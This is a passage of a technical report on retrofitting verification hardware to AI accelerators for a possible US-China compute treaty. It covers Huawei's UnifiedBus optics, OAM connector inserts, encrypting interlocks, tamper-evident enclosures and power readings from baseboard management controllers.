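All the UB links between nodes are optical. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme* reports 56 optical ports per node for UB and eight for the RDMA network, each running at 400 gigabits a second. The ports take removable modules that convert electrical signals to light and back.

The NPUs in a CloudMatrix 384 node almost certainly reach the switches on their own node through copper, although *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) summarizes the design as "100% Optics, 0% Copper". The links between nodes need 48 × 56 × 2 = 5,376 optical modules, because each of the 48 nodes has 56 UB ports and every fibre has a module at both ends. BestHub gives the same total for the whole scale-up network, and it works out to the 14 modules per chip that Patel and colleagues report, which leaves no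 modules for links inside a node.

Two nodes in the same rack also communicate through the racks of switches, so their traffic travels over fibre too. Only jobs that fit on a single node's eight NPUs can keep all their scale-up traffic in copper. A larger job has to send some of its intermediate results through cables and removable modules, which a device could at least physically access. This traffic is more exposed in the Atlas 900 than in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which keeps it inside one rack.

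### HCCS and UnifiedBus

HCCS is Huawei's older name for its links between processors. The original Ascend 910 had three HCCS ports of 30 GB/s each, enough to connect four chips directly to one another. Larger groups also needed another connection, and TechInsights says the chip's two 100-gigabit Ethernet ports are for linking several servers.

In the Atlas 900 A3 manual, Huawei still uses the older name, HCCS, calling the links inside a node HCCS-L1 and those between nodes HCCS-L2. Zuo and colleagues call the same two levels of switching UB, and the manual titles its network description "UnifiedBus", so the two names seem to refer to the same network in this machine. gmt8press' *Huawei showcased its first fully liquid-cooled AI super node overseas* (2026) identifies the version as Lingqu 1.0, Lingqu being the Chinese name for UnifiedBus.

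According to the manual, operators can also divide a SuperPoD into smaller logical SuperPoDs through a line in the job's configuration file. Processors in the same logical SuperPoD communicate over HCCS, and those in different ones communicate over RoCE. For example, a job on 64 processors with a block size of 32 is split into two logical SuperPoDs and uses both networks. With a block size of 64, it would use only HCCS. The prover can therefore change which network carries part of the traffic without moving a cable, and a verifier that monitored only one network would undercount the communication.

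Huawei has promised to share more about UnifiedBus than NVIDIA has about the pins and signals of its SXM sockets. In September 2025 it announced that it would give other companies access to the protocol and a SuperPoD reference design so they could develop compatible products. It also offered partners its NPU modules, CPU boards and server blades as components, and published the source code of the operating system software for UnifiedBus.

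This could save the designers of a verification module a lot of work. With the protocol, they could separate UB traffic into messages and see which processor sent each one, if the traffic isn't encrypted. With the details of the NPU module, they might be able to design an adapter for its socket. But Huawei has offered those details to business partners rather than publishing a pin list, and it might not extend the offer to a project that American inspectors would use.

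A module that decodes UnifiedBus (UB) would have to support several versions of the protocol, even if it worked only with Huawei's accelerators. The Atlas 900 machines already in use run version 1.0. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) dates UnifiedBus 2.0 to September 2025, so the version Huawei opened was presumably 2.0. Huawei introduced another upgrade in September 2026.

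### What changes with the Ascend 950 and 960

Each cabinet in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds 64 Ascend 950DT accelerators, with electrical links inside the cabinet and optical links between cabinets. The boards plug into each other at right angles, which Huawei calls an orthogonal architecture, so they need no cables between them. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes a full system of 8,192 accelerators in 128 cabinets, plus 32 cabinets for communication. Huawei's current product page lists only configurations of 64 and 1,024 accelerators.

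Hiding a job from someone who monitors the fibres is easier in the Atlas 950 than in CloudMatrix384, because a job can use 64 accelerators without using the optical links, compared with eight in CloudMatrix384. TrendForce reports around 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) for the whole of CloudMatrix384, or about 6 per eight-accelerator node. Huawei lists 31.1 petaflops for a 64-accelerator Atlas 950 cabinet at comparable precision. The largest job that a prover could run without using the fibres is therefore about five times as big in the Atlas 950.

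Adding hardware inside the cabinet would also be difficult. The liquid cooling uses blind-mate connectors, which join when a technician slides a board into place. These have some play, but a verification adapter that held the board too far from its normal position could prevent the coolant line from connecting. The cabinet takes three-phase AC at 380 V or DC at 240 or 336 V, so the module would need its own converter or a low-voltage supply from one of Huawei's boards.

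Huawei's next generation will also change the optical links. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* that the Ascend 960 supernode will use near-packaged optics, which place the parts that convert signals to light close to the processors instead of in removable modules. According to Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026), about 5,500 of the new units will replace some 48,000 removable modules in a system of up to 4,096 accelerators. Fibres will still leave the boards, but there will be far fewer removable modules that a verification device could replace.

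The accelerators for this system, the 960DT and 960PR, are due in the first and third quarters of 2027, followed by the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). A preliminary roadmap in DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026) shows each chip's UB bandwidth rising from 1.68 TB/s in the 950DT to 2.2 TB/s in the 960 and 8 TB/s in the 980. A device that could only just keep up with a 950DT would need almost five times the bandwidth to keep up with a 980.

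The older machines will probably stay in use for years. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C are in operation. NDTV Profit attributes a similar number to the Atlas 950, but TechNode's account fits better with Huawei's September 2025 statement that it had shipped over 300 Atlas 900 A3 units that year. A retrofit for Huawei would have to work with removable optics in these older machines, direct electrical connections in the Atlas 950 and near-packaged optics in its successor.

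### OAM in China

Huawei's choices don't represent the whole Chinese industry. Baidu helped write the first full OAM specification, and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, developed an OAM reference system. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Open Acceleration Specification AI Server Design Guide (2023)* summarizes a Chinese guide for building servers around the standard.

The guide builds on OAM 1.5 and OCP's baseboard for eight modules. Designers can use either the fully connected pattern or the hybrid cube mesh. The eight accelerators share four 16-lane PCIe links, which connect the baseboard to the CPUs through switches. A verification module that covered those four links could observe what the CPUs send to all eight accelerators. The guide also requires signals on 56-gigabit-per-second links to weaken by less than 30 decibels between two chips. An adapter with extra connectors would use up part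 of this allowance.

The guide describes out-of-band monitoring of voltage, power, temperature, memory errors and PCIe errors. Operators expect much the same health readings from other servers.

The summary doesn't name any accelerators, so we can't tell from it which Chinese chips use OAM. Baidu's Kunlun line and the accelerators from MetaX, Biren and Enflame are obvious candidates, but a verifier would have to check whether each product uses OAM and which version it follows. That includes Kunlun modules, even though Baidu helped write the standard.

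Even so, designs seem to differ by company rather than by country. NVIDIA and Huawei each have their own, while AMD, Intel and at least some Chinese server designers work with OAM. An adapter for OAM could therefore be useful on both sides of an agreement between the United States and China, but it would not work with NVIDIA's accelerators or, unless the 910C turns out to fit, with Huawei's.

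## Could the module sit between an accelerator and its baseboard?

A verification module between an accelerator and its baseboard could work as an interlock, because all data entering or leaving an OCP Accelerator Module passes through the two connectors underneath it.

The main attraction is that the verifier would not have to trust the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne argue that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers would need less information from the chipmaker and could adapt it to a new accelerator more quickly. IFP, an American think tank, also lists the interlock among the key components of verification hardware, but the essay's author helped write the flexHEG reports, so it isn't independent support.

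### How an interlock would work

One accelerator's work reveals little when a job uses thousands of them, because almost every AI job consists largely of the same matrix multiplications. The pattern of data moving between accelerators reveals much more. Petrie and Aarne want interlocks to control this movement through encryption:

1. The operator declares which accelerators may send data to which others.
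2. The guarantee processor beside each accelerator looks up the public keys of the permitted receivers. It can use a local table or ask an outside authority, which can refuse.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each receiver and sends the copies out.
4. The receivers decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

An accelerator outside the declared group would receive only unreadable data, so a verifier could confirm or limit a cluster's size. The scheme's weak point is that each sender uses one session key for all its receivers, because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators. An attacker who broke into one interlock could therefore read or forge data from every accelerator that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders also periodically sign a summary of their past messages with a private key, which would make forgery harder.

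Interlocks could also help count the operations behind a model. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add its own 2,000 to B's 3,000, which already includes them, and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each interlock keep a separate count for every accelerator and send the list with the data. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

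An interlock cannot directly observe the operations inside an accelerator. It would have to rely on the accelerator's own count of them, which the verifier may not trust, or check the accelerator's claims by repeating a sample of the work. A job that ran for hours in one accelerator's memory without exchanging any data would give the interlock very little to check.

### Four places for an interlock

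Petrie and Aarne list four options: a block on the accelerator die, a chiplet (a separate piece of silicon) near the die, part of the high-bandwidth memory, or a separate component that relays or switches traffic.

The memory option is interesting for a universal design because all leading accelerators use HBM, which varies less between them than most other parts do. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to build computing into it. An interlock in the memory could take snapshots of the workload and recheck some of the calculations. But existing accelerators don't have this kind of memory, and nobody can replace the memory inside a finished package. A block on the die or a chiplet would also require a new product from each chipmaker. Space near the die is tight too, because the layout affects how quickly the accelerator can reach its memory.

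This leaves the separate relay as the only option for a retrofit. Petrie and Aarne favour building the relay into the network card (NIC), where it would cover only the traffic that leaves through that card. A relay at the module connector would also cover the scale-up traffic, but it would have to handle far more data.

### How much data would it have to handle?

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting an H100's traffic at each level. They use AES-256, a standard cipher that puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations per byte. They round this to 50 operations and add half as many again for authentication, for a total of 75 per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations per second, so the share of its computing power needed is

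bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 3,000 GB/s | 225 trillion | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 68 trillion | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 10 trillion | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but their answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.

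At the H100's efficiency and a power draw of 700 W, these shares correspond to about 80 W for HBM, 24 W for NVLink and 3 W for PCIe. Circuits built only for encryption would probably need less power. Encryption need not add much delay, because the device can compute the AES part before the data arrives. A weaker interlock could check the authenticity of a random sample of the traffic, or read the data without encrypting it.

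These requirements grow with each generation of accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 1.68 TB/s of UnifiedBus bandwidth, and encrypting traffic at that rate would take almost twice as many operations per second as encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic. A power meter could stay in service for years, but an interlock that was too slow for the next accelerator would either need replacing or slow the accelerator down.

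Accelerators could also stop an interlock from reading their traffic by encrypting it. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 accelerators leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance, so an interlock could in principle read that traffic. VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts its entire NVLink network. To read that traffic, an interlock would need keys from NVIDIA's chips and could no longer treat the accelerator as a black box. A treaty might instead require operators to switch this encryption off, if the hardware allows it.

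### An insert at the module connector

Physically, the verification module would be an insert, a board with a connector on each face. It would plug into the baseboard, and the accelerator module would plug into the top of it. OAM is the easiest design to assess on paper because its limits are public. The limits below come from draft version 2.0 of the Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification*, and the consequences for an insert are estimates.

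The first problem is height, because an insert would need the standard gap of at least 5 mm both above and below it. The accelerator would rise by 5 mm plus the thickness of the insert's board, or probably 7 to 8 mm. The screws that run through the module and baseboard would have to be longer, and the insert would need holes for the module's alignment pins. The drawings are public, so this is ordinary mechanical work.

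The cooler would rise by the same amount and might hit the lid of the server or pull on its coolant pipes. A shorter heat sink would fit but cool less well. The interlock's chips would also be hard to cool. A metal stiffener under the accelerator module takes up most of the space above the insert, so the chips would have to go below the insert, in a 5 mm gap with little airflow, or on a part of the board that sticks out to the side.

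The amount of signal loss an insert adds depends on what it does. A passive insert at each end of the link would add a connector and some wiring, which weaken the signal. Each 10 decibels (dB) of loss cuts the signal's power to a tenth. In the specification's example for the fastest links, the signal can lose up to 30 dB between one chip and another. The two modules may account for 8 dB each, which leaves 14 dB for the baseboard. If each insert added 2 dB of loss, the baseboard's allowance would fall to 10 dB, and a server whose baseboard already used 12 dB would exceed the limit.

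An active insert avoids most of this loss because it receives each signal and sends out a fresh one. Some OAM baseboards already use chips called retimers to do this on links that leave the board. But an OAM can have 128 lanes across its host link and its links to other modules. An insert that relayed all of them would need 128 lanes facing the module and another 128 facing the baseboard. Assuming each of these 256 lanes drew half a watt, the insert would draw 128 W before doing any verification, and eight inserts would add about a kilowatt to the server. Such a device would be more like a network switch than the small, simple processor that inspectors would like to examine.

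Passing power through to the accelerator is much easier. A 1,000 W module draws about 23 A at 44 V, spread over 100 pins. The connector's maximum contact resistance is 30 milliohms per pin, so the extra supply contacts would waste only about 0.2 W. The version 2.0 connector could also power the insert, but in version 1 a module drawing the full 700 W would leave only 4 W for it at the lowest supply voltage.

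These figures apply only to OAM. SXM and Huawei's modules have no public pin lists, so we can't calculate the margins for an insert there. The same physical problems would almost certainly arise, and each family of connectors would need its own board.

### A working interlock for PCIe

A simpler insert could relay only the 16 lanes of the host link and pass the scale-up traffic straight through without monitoring it.

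*ccAI* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) describes a working prototype of an interlock for this kind of traffic. A reprogrammable chip sits between an accelerator card and the server's PCIe bus. The chip reads every packet's header, which shows the sender, destination and memory address, and blocks packets that break its rules. It decrypts sensitive data before passing it to the accelerator and encrypts the results on the way back. It also checks that nobody has altered the commands.

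The prototype worked with three NVIDIA GPUs and with accelerators from Tenstorrent and the Chinese company Enflame, without changes to their drivers. In the main tests, which ran the Llama 2 language model on an NVIDIA A100, the reported slowdown was 0.05% to 5.67%. These results are good evidence that one design can work across vendors that share a standard link.

However, Wang and colleagues built ccAI to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud operator. They trust the accelerator's firmware and the protected software environment in which the customer's programs run. In a treaty, the customer could be the prover, so a verifier would have to control the rules and keys instead. The prototype's controller handles unencrypted data just before it reaches the accelerator, so a modified version could presumably inspect that data. The tests also used an A100, whose PCIe link is half as fast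 as an H100's, and the prototype did not cover NVLink.

### How large should the enclosure be?

An operator could defeat an insert by undoing four screws and plugging the accelerator directly into the baseboard. A secure enclosure therefore has to hold the accelerator and the interlock together. Petrie and colleagues note that several accelerators in one enclosure could share a single guarantee processor.

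The size of the enclosure determines which traffic the interlock must handle, because data that stays inside doesn't need protection from someone outside. It also determines how often technicians need to open the enclosure. During the Llama 3 training run, confirmed hardware problems caused at most 363 interruptions across 16,000 accelerators in 54 days. The last column of the table applies that rate to each enclosure.

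| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Traffic crossing the boundary | Average time between hardware problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package or module | 1 | Host link, scale-up network | 6.5 years |
| NVL72 tray | 4 | NVLink, other networks | 20 months |
| HGX server | 8 | Networks outside the server | 10 months |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | Networks outside the rack | 33 days |

These intervals are probably too short, since some of the problems were in other parts of the cluster and a restart may have fixed others. Still, the difference between one accelerator and 72 is large. Opening an enclosure for repairs gives the prover a chance to tamper with it, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open it once it is closed.

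They suggest including spare accelerators so that operators can leave failed ones in place. If permanent failures occurred at a tenth of the rate above, an NVL72 rack would lose four or five accelerators in four years. Spares suit the NVL72 because all its accelerators connect through central switches. In Google's TPU systems, accelerators connect in a grid, so one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

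A small enclosure has security advantages. An attacker who opens it gains access to only one accelerator, and it has less surface in which to find a flaw. Tampering with logic protected at the chip level would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild microscopic wiring. A manufacturer could also add this protection early in the supply chain. But the enclosure has to fit one particular chip or module, and it leaves all the scale-up traffic outside.

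A larger enclosure needs less tailoring to each product, especially if it follows standard tray or rack dimensions. For a retrofit, enclosing a whole server or rack therefore looks more practical than enclosing a module, but the best size differs between vendors. An enclosure around an NVL72 rack contains the entire scale-up network, whereas Huawei's CloudMatrix384 spreads its network over 16 racks joined by fibre. An enclosure around one of those racks would still need to protect the UnifiedBus traffic leaving it.

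False alarms are another drawback. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that even a low false-alarm rate per chip could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. If the enclosure destroys the accelerators when it detects tampering, one false alarm in a rack could destroy 72 of them.

### Getting the heat out

A secure boundary can run between the chip and its cooler, or it can enclose both. A layer between them has to be thin and conduct heat very well. OCP expects the material that already fills this space to have a thermal resistance of 0.1 to 0.2 °C·cm²/W. If a security layer added another 0.1 °C·cm²/W, a 1,000 W chip with 10 cm² of silicon would run 10 °C hotter. That is a substantial increase, since OCP's reference cold plate keeps the surface of a 1,000 W chip about 20 °C above the incoming coolant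 under ideal conditions, but colder coolant could offset it.

If the boundary also encloses the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the boundary. The OAM specification puts the limit for air cooling at about 600 W per module and recommends an airflow of 0.158 cubic feet per minute for each watt. Eight modules at that limit need about 760 cubic feet (21 cubic metres) of air per minute. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, which would block any straight path for a probe. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. But foam resists airflow, so the fans would have to work harder.

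Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. The coolant pipes could pass through the boundary behind a similar protective layer. Alternatively, a closed coolant loop inside the boundary could transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid would cross. The heat exchanger would be easier to fit in a rack than around a single module.

Most of this is still a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers have not extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on high-performance AI chips, and that much of the research is on low-power devices such as smart cards. Petrie and Aarne list a tamper-evident enclosure for AI servers as future work, and estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, to develop the whole system, including the interlock and enclosure, into a mature prototype.

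The ccAI design comes closer to a complete device. It puts the controller, the accelerator and the link between them in a sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. A security chip regularly reads the sensors and includes their status in a signed report, so a remote user can check whether anyone has opened the chassis. Wang and colleagues tested the system's speed and compatibility, but not how well the chassis would withstand a state trying to open it undetected.

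## What can a module learn through the baseboard management controller?

A verification module that queried the baseboard management controller (BMC) could learn how much power each accelerator draws, how hot it is, and which hardware and firmware the server contains. It would not observe the workload. The module could use an ordinary Ethernet port, so this option needs almost no mechanical work, but its weakness is that the prover runs the BMC.

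### What a BMC does

A BMC has its own processor, memory and network interface, and its power supply is independent of the host, according to openUBMC, a Chinese open-source project for BMC software. The BMC therefore keeps working when the host's CPUs are off or have crashed.

Cisco's September 2026 guide to a server with eight NVIDIA B300 accelerators gives a good idea of what a BMC offers. The BMC's web page lists the server's processors, drives, accelerators and firmware versions. The BMC also keeps separate logs of hardware faults and administrators' actions. Administrators can use it to operate the server's keyboard and screen, install an operating system or cut the power. A prover is unlikely to give a rival's inspectors all of those powers, so a verification module would probably get a read-only account.

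### How a power reading leaves the server

In OCP's design for a baseboard with several accelerator modules, a power reading passes through two management controllers:

1. A sensor on the accelerator module measures the power.
2. A controller on the accelerator baseboard collects the readings from all the modules.
3. The host BMC, which manages the whole server, requests the readings from the baseboard's controller.
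4. The operator's software, or a verification module, requests them from the host BMC over the management network.

NVIDIA's name for the baseboard's controller is HMC. OCP documents call it a UBBMC or an accelerator management controller.

Several standards divide up the work:

| Standard | Job |
|---|---|
| I2C and I3C | Carry electrical signals between chips over two wires |
| MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol) | Gives each device an address and delivers messages to it |
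| PLDM (Platform Level Data Model) | Describes sensors, controls and firmware in a common format |
| SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) | Lets a device prove its identity and report its firmware |
| IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface) | Connects operators to the BMC, mainly on older systems |
| Redfish | Connects operators to the BMC through web requests |

The industry association DMTF develops MCTP, PLDM, SPDM and Redfish. Its *PMCI* page describes MCTP and PLDM as standards for communication "inside the box", and DMTF presents Redfish as the replacement for older interfaces such as IPMI.

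PLDM saves a lot of custom programming. For example, an accelerator card can send a record that identifies sensor 10 as a temperature sensor for GPU 1, with readings in degrees Celsius. The BMC can then interpret sensor 10's readings without being programmed for that particular card.

The management connections are far too slow to carry a copy of the workload, so the BMC has to work with summaries. Norton and Ober list four connections on NVIDIA's H100 baseboard: two I2C buses, one USB 2.0 link and one lane of PCIe 2.0. An I2C bus at its maximum of 400 kHz moves about 50 kilobytes a second, while an H100's NVLink moves 18 million times as much. Even the PCIe lane has about a thousandth of NVLink's bandwidth.

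SPDM provides stronger evidence than a sensor reading because the accelerator signs its answers. The BMC sends a random number, and the accelerator signs it with a private key and provides a certificate for that key. The BMC then requests signed measurements of the accelerator's firmware, usually hashes (short digital fingerprints). If the verifier chooses the random number and checks the signatures itself, the BMC cannot fake an accelerator or alter the measurements. But the signatures don't prove which server the accelerator is in, and the verifier still has to trust the chip.

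Power readings don't necessarily have this protection. OCP requires SPDM commands for certificates, challenges and firmware measurements, but not for the key exchange that would let a device protect its other messages. An accelerator could therefore meet OCP's requirements and still send unsigned power readings, which either controller could change.

### What OCP has standardised

In October 2023, Microsoft announced a joint effort with AMD, Google, Meta and NVIDIA to standardise GPU management, according to Converge Digest's *OCP targets standard for GPU management* (2023). The companies wanted to spend less time adapting data centres to each new accelerator.

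*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a specification by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, covers both separate PCIe cards and baseboards with several accelerators. Version 0.5 has six authors, four from NVIDIA and one each from Microsoft and Google.

| Subject | What version 0.5 standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Manufacturer, product name, part number and serial number | Manufacturing date and product version |
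| Sensors | Power, temperature and health, where the hardware has the sensors | Extra readings |
| Controls | A power cap for a whole card | A power cap for each accelerator on it |
| Security | SPDM 1.1 or later, with fresh signed measurements | The choice among several algorithms |
| Performance counters and debug logs | Nothing yet | Future standards or vendor messages |

Cards must reliably provide sensor readings once a second. Baseboards must offer Redfish over a network connection, with a slower I2C or I3C connection for frequent power and temperature readings.

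The gap for performance counters matters because counters reveal more about a workload than temperature does. Blocker and colleagues write that vendors will need some messages of their own, and define a common outer format for them. Its two-byte message-type field allows 65,536 types for each vendor. A verification module could recognise the outer format of every such message without being able to interpret its contents.

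OCP has since produced a version newer than 0.5. NVIDIA's code for OpenBMC, an open-source BMC project, cites a "v1 spec" and uses 8 for the OCP type and 9 for the OCP version, where version 0.5 specifies 12 and 1. A module that strictly followed version 0.5 might reject messages from newer hardware.

BMC code published by Google shows that NVIDIA's own messages include fields for power limits, clock speeds, and an accelerator's rack, slot and type of NVLink partner. An inspector could use the position fields to check which accelerators are supposed to share an NVLink network.

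Redfish has a separate list of requirements, called a profile. *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, by Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu, describes one that covers 24 types of resource, from processors and sensors to port metrics. The profile labels the items within each type as required, recommended or optional, and a software tool tests whether a product complies. Treaty inspectors could run the same tool on each server model before relying on that model's readings.

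The port metrics may be the most interesting to a verifier, since Redfish has fields for the bytes a port sends and receives. High traffic between accelerators that the prover had declared to be working separately would be suspicious. However, the hardware under inspection produces these counts, and a vendor can leave optional fields empty and still comply with the profile.

The specification also includes commands that create memory and PCIe errors so that operators can test how their systems respond. An entry in the error log is therefore weak evidence of a real fault. If a treaty lets technicians open a sealed enclosure for repairs, the prover could create errors to justify opening it.

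### Which controllers and firmware do the vendors use?

The server maker usually chooses the host BMC and its firmware. Two servers with the same NVIDIA baseboard can therefore have different management interfaces.

| Accelerators | Controller on the baseboard | Host BMC firmware | Standard and vendor-specific data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA HGX | HMC | Depends on the server maker; AMI code in NVIDIA's DGX B200 | Power, energy, temperature and firmware, plus NVIDIA's power profiles |
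| AMD Instinct | Accelerator management controller, if the baseboard follows OCP's design | Depends on the server maker | OCP's Redfish profile, which AMD helped develop, plus AMD's own fields |
| Intel Gaudi | Depends on the baseboard | Depends on the server maker | Readings over OAM's management bus, plus Intel's own fields |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei's own board design | iBMC, or software based on openUBMC | Server health and power, plus fields that each server maker can change |

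Most server makers buy their BMC chips from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, while Huawei uses its own. For a module on the network, the BMC's firmware matters more than the chip.

Much BMC firmware is commercial. AMI, an American firmware company, sells an add-on that lets its BMC software manage NVIDIA accelerator boards. AMI says it has tested the add-on with NVIDIA's validation software. OpenBMC is the main open-source alternative. Google's published BMC code includes a configuration for NVIDIA's GB200 that links each temperature sensor to a particular GPU in OpenBMC's inventory.

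AMD belongs to the group that wrote the Redfish profile, so its newer baseboards are good candidates for a common interface. Intel is not among the five companies that Sathappan and colleagues name. Its Gaudi modules must still provide OAM's common management bus, but a BMC that reads this bus may present the results in its own way. DMTF's *PLDM Accelerator Modeling* (2024) doesn't prevent this, because it is an informative document rather than a binding standard.

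Huawei's traditional BMC system is called iBMC. OpenStack's *Huawei iBMC Driver*, a proposal for open-source cloud software, adds support for controlling two series of Huawei servers through iBMC's web interface as well as IPMI. According to Shenzhou Kuntai (2024), a server brand that planned to build its own BMC software on openUBMC, Huawei announced in September 2024 that it was making openUBMC open source. The project released version 26.06 on 30 June 2026.

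Open code is easier to inspect, but there would still be a lot to read. openUBMC 25.09 contains 565,000 new lines of code from developers at 17 organisations, according to its release notes. Kunpeng, Huawei's CPU business, supplies the underlying operating system and framework, and openUBMC promises open interfaces to them. The source code behind an open interface may be unpublished, so inspectors would need to establish how much of this layer they can read and rebuild.

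### The same query on different systems

Suppose a module asks how much power the first accelerator is drawing. The number is in a different place on each of these systems:

| System | Location of the power reading |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX H100 | `gpuPower_avg_0`, in a report covering the whole server |
| NVIDIA DGX B200 | `PowerWatts`, under `Systems/HGX_Baseboard_0/Processors/GPU_0` |
| Lenovo server with NVIDIA GPUs | `PowerWatts`, under `Systems/1/Processors/GPU1` |
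| Baseboard that follows OCP's model | Environment metrics for `GPU_X`, under an entry named `UBB` |

The NVIDIA paths come from NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a guide to its power-management software. Lenovo's *GET – GPU EnvironmentMetrics properties* gives the Lenovo path only for NVIDIA GPUs in servers with AMD CPUs, so the path may not work on every Lenovo server. An AMD baseboard that follows OCP's model should match the last row.

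On an Ascend server, where a module finds information through the controller may depend on which company built the server. Huawei's partners can customise the Redfish, web and IPMI interfaces, according to openUBMC. A module's designers would have to test servers from several partners as well as Huawei's own.

Differences in where servers list their processors are a small problem, because a Redfish client can start at a server's root entry and follow links to the processors. Designers can give the module a small configuration file for each exception.

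It is more dangerous when documents give the same field or GPU number different meanings. For the DGX B200, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* numbers the GPUs from 1 to 8 and uses the `Reading` field under `PowerLimitWatts` for current power use, with 64.388 W as an example. NVIDIA's power-management guide numbers the same GPUs from 0 to 7, and its example shows 700 W in that field and the current use, 64.342 W, in `PowerWatts`. A module that relied on the wrong description could record an idle accelerator as running at 700 W.

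A query about firmware identity can go wrong in a similar way. To check the BMC's version, NVIDIA's software reads an entry for the "HGX BMC" on the H100 system and one for the "Host BMC" on the B200. These names suggest two different controllers, one on the accelerator baseboard and one for the whole server. On the GB200 system, the software reads the version from a field that NVIDIA added to Redfish. A verifier would therefore have to specify which controller's firmware to identify.

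Identifying the installed accelerator also takes two steps. The module can first read the manufacturer, part number and serial number, which OCP requires vendors to store in a small memory chip. Anyone who can rewrite or replace that chip can copy another accelerator's details, so the module should also obtain an SPDM signature, which is much harder to copy.

### What power readings can show

Power readings work well for distinguishing idle accelerators from busy ones. In NVIDIA's example for the DGX H100, one GPU averages 63 W against a limit of 700 W. Eight GPUs would use about 12 kilowatt-hours a day at 63 W and 134 at 700 W. A prover who reported the higher figure could not plausibly claim the server had been idle all day.

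Converting energy into an amount of computation is harder. At its rated speed and 700 W, an H100 can perform about 2.8 trillion simple integer operations per joule. Multiplying this by the energy used gives a rough estimate of the most computation the chip could have done. But that estimate could be too low, because NVIDIA lets operators reduce the power limit, down to 200 W on this system, and chips often do more work per joule at lower power. A verifier would need to measure each accelerator's efficiency at several power settings before using energy to set a firm upper bound on computation.

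Changes in power over time add some information about the workload. A large training job repeats the same sequence of calculations and data exchanges, so its power may rise and fall regularly, whereas a chatbot's power depends more on how many people are using it. But readings taken once a second cannot reliably show a pattern that repeats more often than every two seconds. An operator can also limit or smooth power for ordinary engineering reasons, which would make different workloads look more alike.

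On NVIDIA's newer systems, the BMC also reports which power profiles the GPU supports and which are active. Operators choose a profile for a type of workload, so the active profiles are a clue to what the GPU is running. But they only show the operator's settings and don't prove that the operator ran the matching workload.

These readings could support a claim that a server was off or idle, or contradict a claim about how heavily the prover had used it. None of them can distinguish a training run that a treaty permits from a banned run of similar size.

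### A module on the management port

A module would be easier to attach to the servers' management ports than to any other connection. It could sit in the rack and reach the ports through a network switch. It would need a cable and a few tens of watts from the rack's power supply, but no space or cooling inside the servers. One module could query every server in the rack, since each reply is only a small amount of text.

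The module would work best as a separate client of the BMC with its own read-only account. If it instead recorded the operator's traffic from the middle of the cable, the web requests it captured would normally be encrypted. It could also miss some commands, because administrators of a DGX B200 can reach the BMC from the server's own operating system through an internal network connection.

The readings would be only as reliable as the BMC. An administrator can set its clock, clear its event log and reset it to factory settings, and may have legitimate reasons to do so. The DGX B200 normally installs only newer firmware, but NVIDIA documents a setting that overrides this. A module that recorded every log entry and firmware version as it appeared could detect later changes, but it could not verify that a reading was true when the BMC first reported it.

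Signed firmware helps if the verifier trusts the company that signs it. The DGX B200 has a separate security chip for the BMC, and Shenzhou Kuntai says Huawei's BMC starts from a root of trust in silicon. These features make it harder for an outsider to replace the firmware, but a signature from NVIDIA or Huawei would probably satisfy only one side. If the prover is a large cloud company that builds and signs its own BMC firmware, it will have written the software that reports on it.

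BMC firmware has also had serious security flaws, so official, signed software does not guarantee honest readings.

A BMC that both sides had inspected would be a much better source. The Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation to showcase LibreBMC, a fully open-source POWER-based BMC* (2022) announced a full demonstration of one open design, which makes a jointly inspected controller at least plausible. In servers that keep the BMC on a removable card, a verifier might be able to replace the prover's controller instead of querying it. But even a trustworthy BMC would depend on the sensors and the baseboard's controller for its readings.

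### Can an independent meter check the readings?

A verifier could check the BMC's power readings against a trusted meter on the server's power cable. If the BMC reported 2 kW while the server was drawing 10 kW, the meter would show the true figure. This would be a strong safeguard against large, sustained false power reports.

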